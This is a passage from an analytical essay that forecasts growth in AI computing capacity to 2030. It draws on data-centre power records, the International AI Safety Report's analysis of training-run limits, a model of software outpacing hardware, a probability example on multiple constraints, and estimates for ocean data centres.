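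The plans show a clear slowdown, in which the record would double only about every 18 months between June 2026 and May 2028. Starting from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, doubling at that rate would give a site of 7 GW by the end of 2030, compared with 33 GW if the record doubled every ten months.

Longer lead times could explain the slowdown, but it could also appear because Epoch AI's list includes only sites where construction has started. A fast builder could still begin a record-breaking site in 2027. Delays, on the other hand, would make growth slower than the list suggests. For example, Epoch AI projects that the Stargate campus in New Mexico will be complete in 2028, but SemiAnalysis doesn't expect it to have its first power until 2029.

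Computing capacity is growing faster than power use because newer chips do more computing per watt. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI's list of planned sites implies that it will double about every eight months until January 2028. Meta's Hyperion would then have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s and use about half as much power per H100 equivalent as Colossus 2. A power shortage can therefore slow growth in megawatts much more than growth in computing capacity.

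The largest sites are also being built faster than forecast in the lead-time essay. The essay gave late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, which Epoch AI now expects in 2028. It also cited a plan for 1.2 GW at Abilene by 2026. That plan was close to schedule, since Abilene had 824 MW of IT power in November 2026, or roughly 1.0–1.2 GW including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI (2025) had already found that gigawatt data centres can take two years or less to build, compared with 2–3 years in the essay's table.

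None of these records measures the world's total capacity, because companies can spread their chips over many sites. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in the total is slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may just reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips reach customers. Some suppliers' shipments are growing much faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI processors doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

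An AI company's computing power can also grow faster than the world total if the company takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Both rates exceed the 2.2-fold growth in the lead-time essay, but that figure measures spending, and a dollar buys more computing each year.

Capital spending is the strongest evidence that investors don't wait. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had doubled to 1.4% of GDP. These companies are paying for sites that will open in 2028 before they know what the 2026 sites will earn. Suppliers are also building ahead, and TSMC has nearly 20 factories under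 construction at once.

As long as this continues, a delay of up to 1.8 years is more plausible than the full five years. That could change quickly, because companies that spend more than they take in depend on lenders or shareholders for the difference. Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If lenders later insist on seeing returns before each new round of funding, companies would begin to face the waits that Epoch AI described.

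### Whether the largest models will hit a limit before 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), checks the limits one at a time. It reports that the amount of computing developers can use to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4–16 GW. Bengio and colleagues think the power plants and connections under construction in the United States can probably support runs of about 10 GW, partly by linking data centres in different regions. They conclude that an energy shortage is unlikely to stop the growth before the end of the decade. However, 10 GW would not be enough for runs at the upper end of their range.

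Bengio and colleagues think chip production leaves more room for growth. At current rates, the largest training runs would use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 by 2030, and they think chipmakers could support 100,000 times as much as GPT-4. New factories take three to five years to build, but a single AI company can also get more chips by buying a larger share of those produced. They therefore call the limits on chip production significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030, "if investment is sustained". They don't know whether it will be, and they list chip manufacturing, energy and capital spending among the gaps in the evidence.

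A tenfold margin would last only about 17 months beyond 2030 at fivefold growth a year. The report also came out in February 2026, before most of that year's rise in memory prices, but the memory shortage would have to be extremely severe to use up the whole margin by 2030.

This conclusion doesn't apply to total capacity. Suppose a company's largest training run uses 10% of its computing capacity, and the largest runs grow fivefold a year while total capacity grows 2.5-fold. The share used by the largest run then doubles every year and reaches 80% after three years. Because it can't double again, training can from then on grow only as fast as total capacity, unless the runs last longer. Until then, the largest runs could keep growing at the same rate even if growth in total capacity had slowed.

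### When software gets ahead of hardware

AI could also improve faster than anyone can build the computers to run it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI systems that help to develop better ones, and adds a physical condition:

$$C_{\text{req}}(x) \le C_{\text{phys}}(t)$$

Here x is how capable the software is, C_req is the computing needed to run AI at that level, and C_phys is the computing that the available power, cooling and buildings can support. When the condition fails, nobody can deploy the software even though it exists.

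Burtsev measures the margin at the moment when the software first reaches AGI. Physical headroom, F, is the computing available at that moment divided by the computing that AGI needs. In one of his scenarios, the software gets from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is far more capable than people, in 11.8 years. ASI needs 100 times as much computing, and physical capacity grows at a rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28%. The delays below follow from those figures:

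| Headroom at AGI | Delay to AGI | Delay to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none |
| 2 | none | 3.8 years |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 7.7 years |

With a headroom of 8, capacity grows to 154 times what AGI needs by the time the software reaches ASI, which is more than enough. It grows to only 38 times what AGI needs with a headroom of 2.

Burtsev presents these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, and the assumed growth rate is far below today's. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. At that rate, a headroom of 2 would cause no delay in this scenario, and a headroom of 0.75 would delay AGI by less than four months.

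Physical limits matter more in a forecast when software improves faster. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from AGI to ASI in about five months. Starting with a headroom of 2, computing capacity would need about four years to catch up, even at 2.6-fold growth.

The calculation assumes that a hardware shortage doesn't slow software development. In practice, researchers need computing to test their ideas, so a shortage could delay software as well as hardware. Burtsev says more computing could strengthen the feedback from AI to AI research, but he leaves this effect out of these cases.

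### Why several uncertain limits lower the forecast

The main limit on total AI computing capacity can change from year to year, as it did in 2025 when memory replaced chip packaging. If new factories end the memory shortage, the main limit could become wafers or power.

A small invented example shows what this does to a forecast. Three limits determine how many gigawatts of AI computing the world can add in a year. Each is equally likely to have a bad year or a good one, and the three are independent:

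| Limit | Bad year | Good year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 20 GW | 40 GW | 30 GW |
| Power | 24 GW | 48 GW | 36 GW |
| Construction of sites | 28 GW | 52 GW | 40 GW |

A forecaster who takes the lowest average will predict 30 GW. The possible results are lower on average:

| What happens | Chance | Total added | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad year for memory | 1/2 | 20 GW | memory |
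| Good for memory, bad for power | 1/4 | 24 GW | power |
| Good for both, bad for construction | 1/8 | 28 GW | construction |
| Good for all three | 1/8 | 40 GW | memory |

The average is 24.5 GW. It has to be below 30 because the total can never exceed what memory allows, and power or construction sometimes holds it lower still. In general,

$$\text{E}[\min(X_1, \ldots, X_n)] \le \min(\text{E}[X_1], \ldots, \text{E}[X_n])$$

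where E stands for the average. Adding more uncertain limits can only lower the forecast, even if their averages are comfortably high. Without construction, the average in this example would be 26 GW.

The gap depends on how the limits move together. If all three had their bad years at the same time because of a single cause, such as a trade dispute, the result would be either 20 GW or 40 GW with equal probability, and the average would be the full 30 GW. A shared cause makes it more likely that everything goes well at once, as it does with the deliveries for a single project.

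Ending one shortage also adds less to total capacity than the size of the shortage suggests. If new factories guaranteed a good year for memory, the average capacity that memory supply allows would rise by 10 GW, but the average total would rise by only 4.5 GW, to 29 GW. Power would then be the limit in half of all cases.

### What capacity at sea would add

For now, data centres at sea are too small to affect a global forecast. The stated capacity of the Shanghai site is about 0.1% of the 25 GW that the world's AI chips needed in late 2025. Panthalassa's fleet would reach 1 GW in early 2034 on the fastest growth path considered. If the world total grew by only 30% a year, far more slowly than now, it would be around 200 GW by then, and the fleet would make up 0.5% of it.

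In the earlier examples, wave-powered nodes could run their computers two-thirds of the time, and an average of 88% of their servers were working. At those rates, a one-gigawatt fleet would do about 59% as much computing as the same chips on land with steady power and regular repairs.

If power is the binding constraint, the nodes add computing capacity equivalent to 0.59 GW on land. If chips are the binding constraint, the nodes use chips that sites on land could have run, and total computing capacity falls by the equivalent of 0.41 GW.

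In the example above, power or construction is the limit in three cases out of eight and memory in the other five. The average effect of the nodes is

$$\tfrac{3}{8} \times 0.59 - \tfrac{5}{8} \times 0.41 \approx -0.04 \text{ GW,}$$

or practically nothing. If power were certain to be the limit, the same fleet would be worth its full 0.59 GW. Its owner could avoid the loss by leaving the nodes empty when chips are short, but would still have paid for the hulls.

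This applies only to nodes that generate their own electricity. Barges and seabed data centres that connect to the grid or to an existing wind farm do not add to the power supply.

A forecast for 2030 can reasonably leave out data centres at sea. None of the companies building them is likely to have 700 MW running by then, and that is roughly the width of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate for New Carlisle alone, which ranges from about 740 to 1,450 MW.
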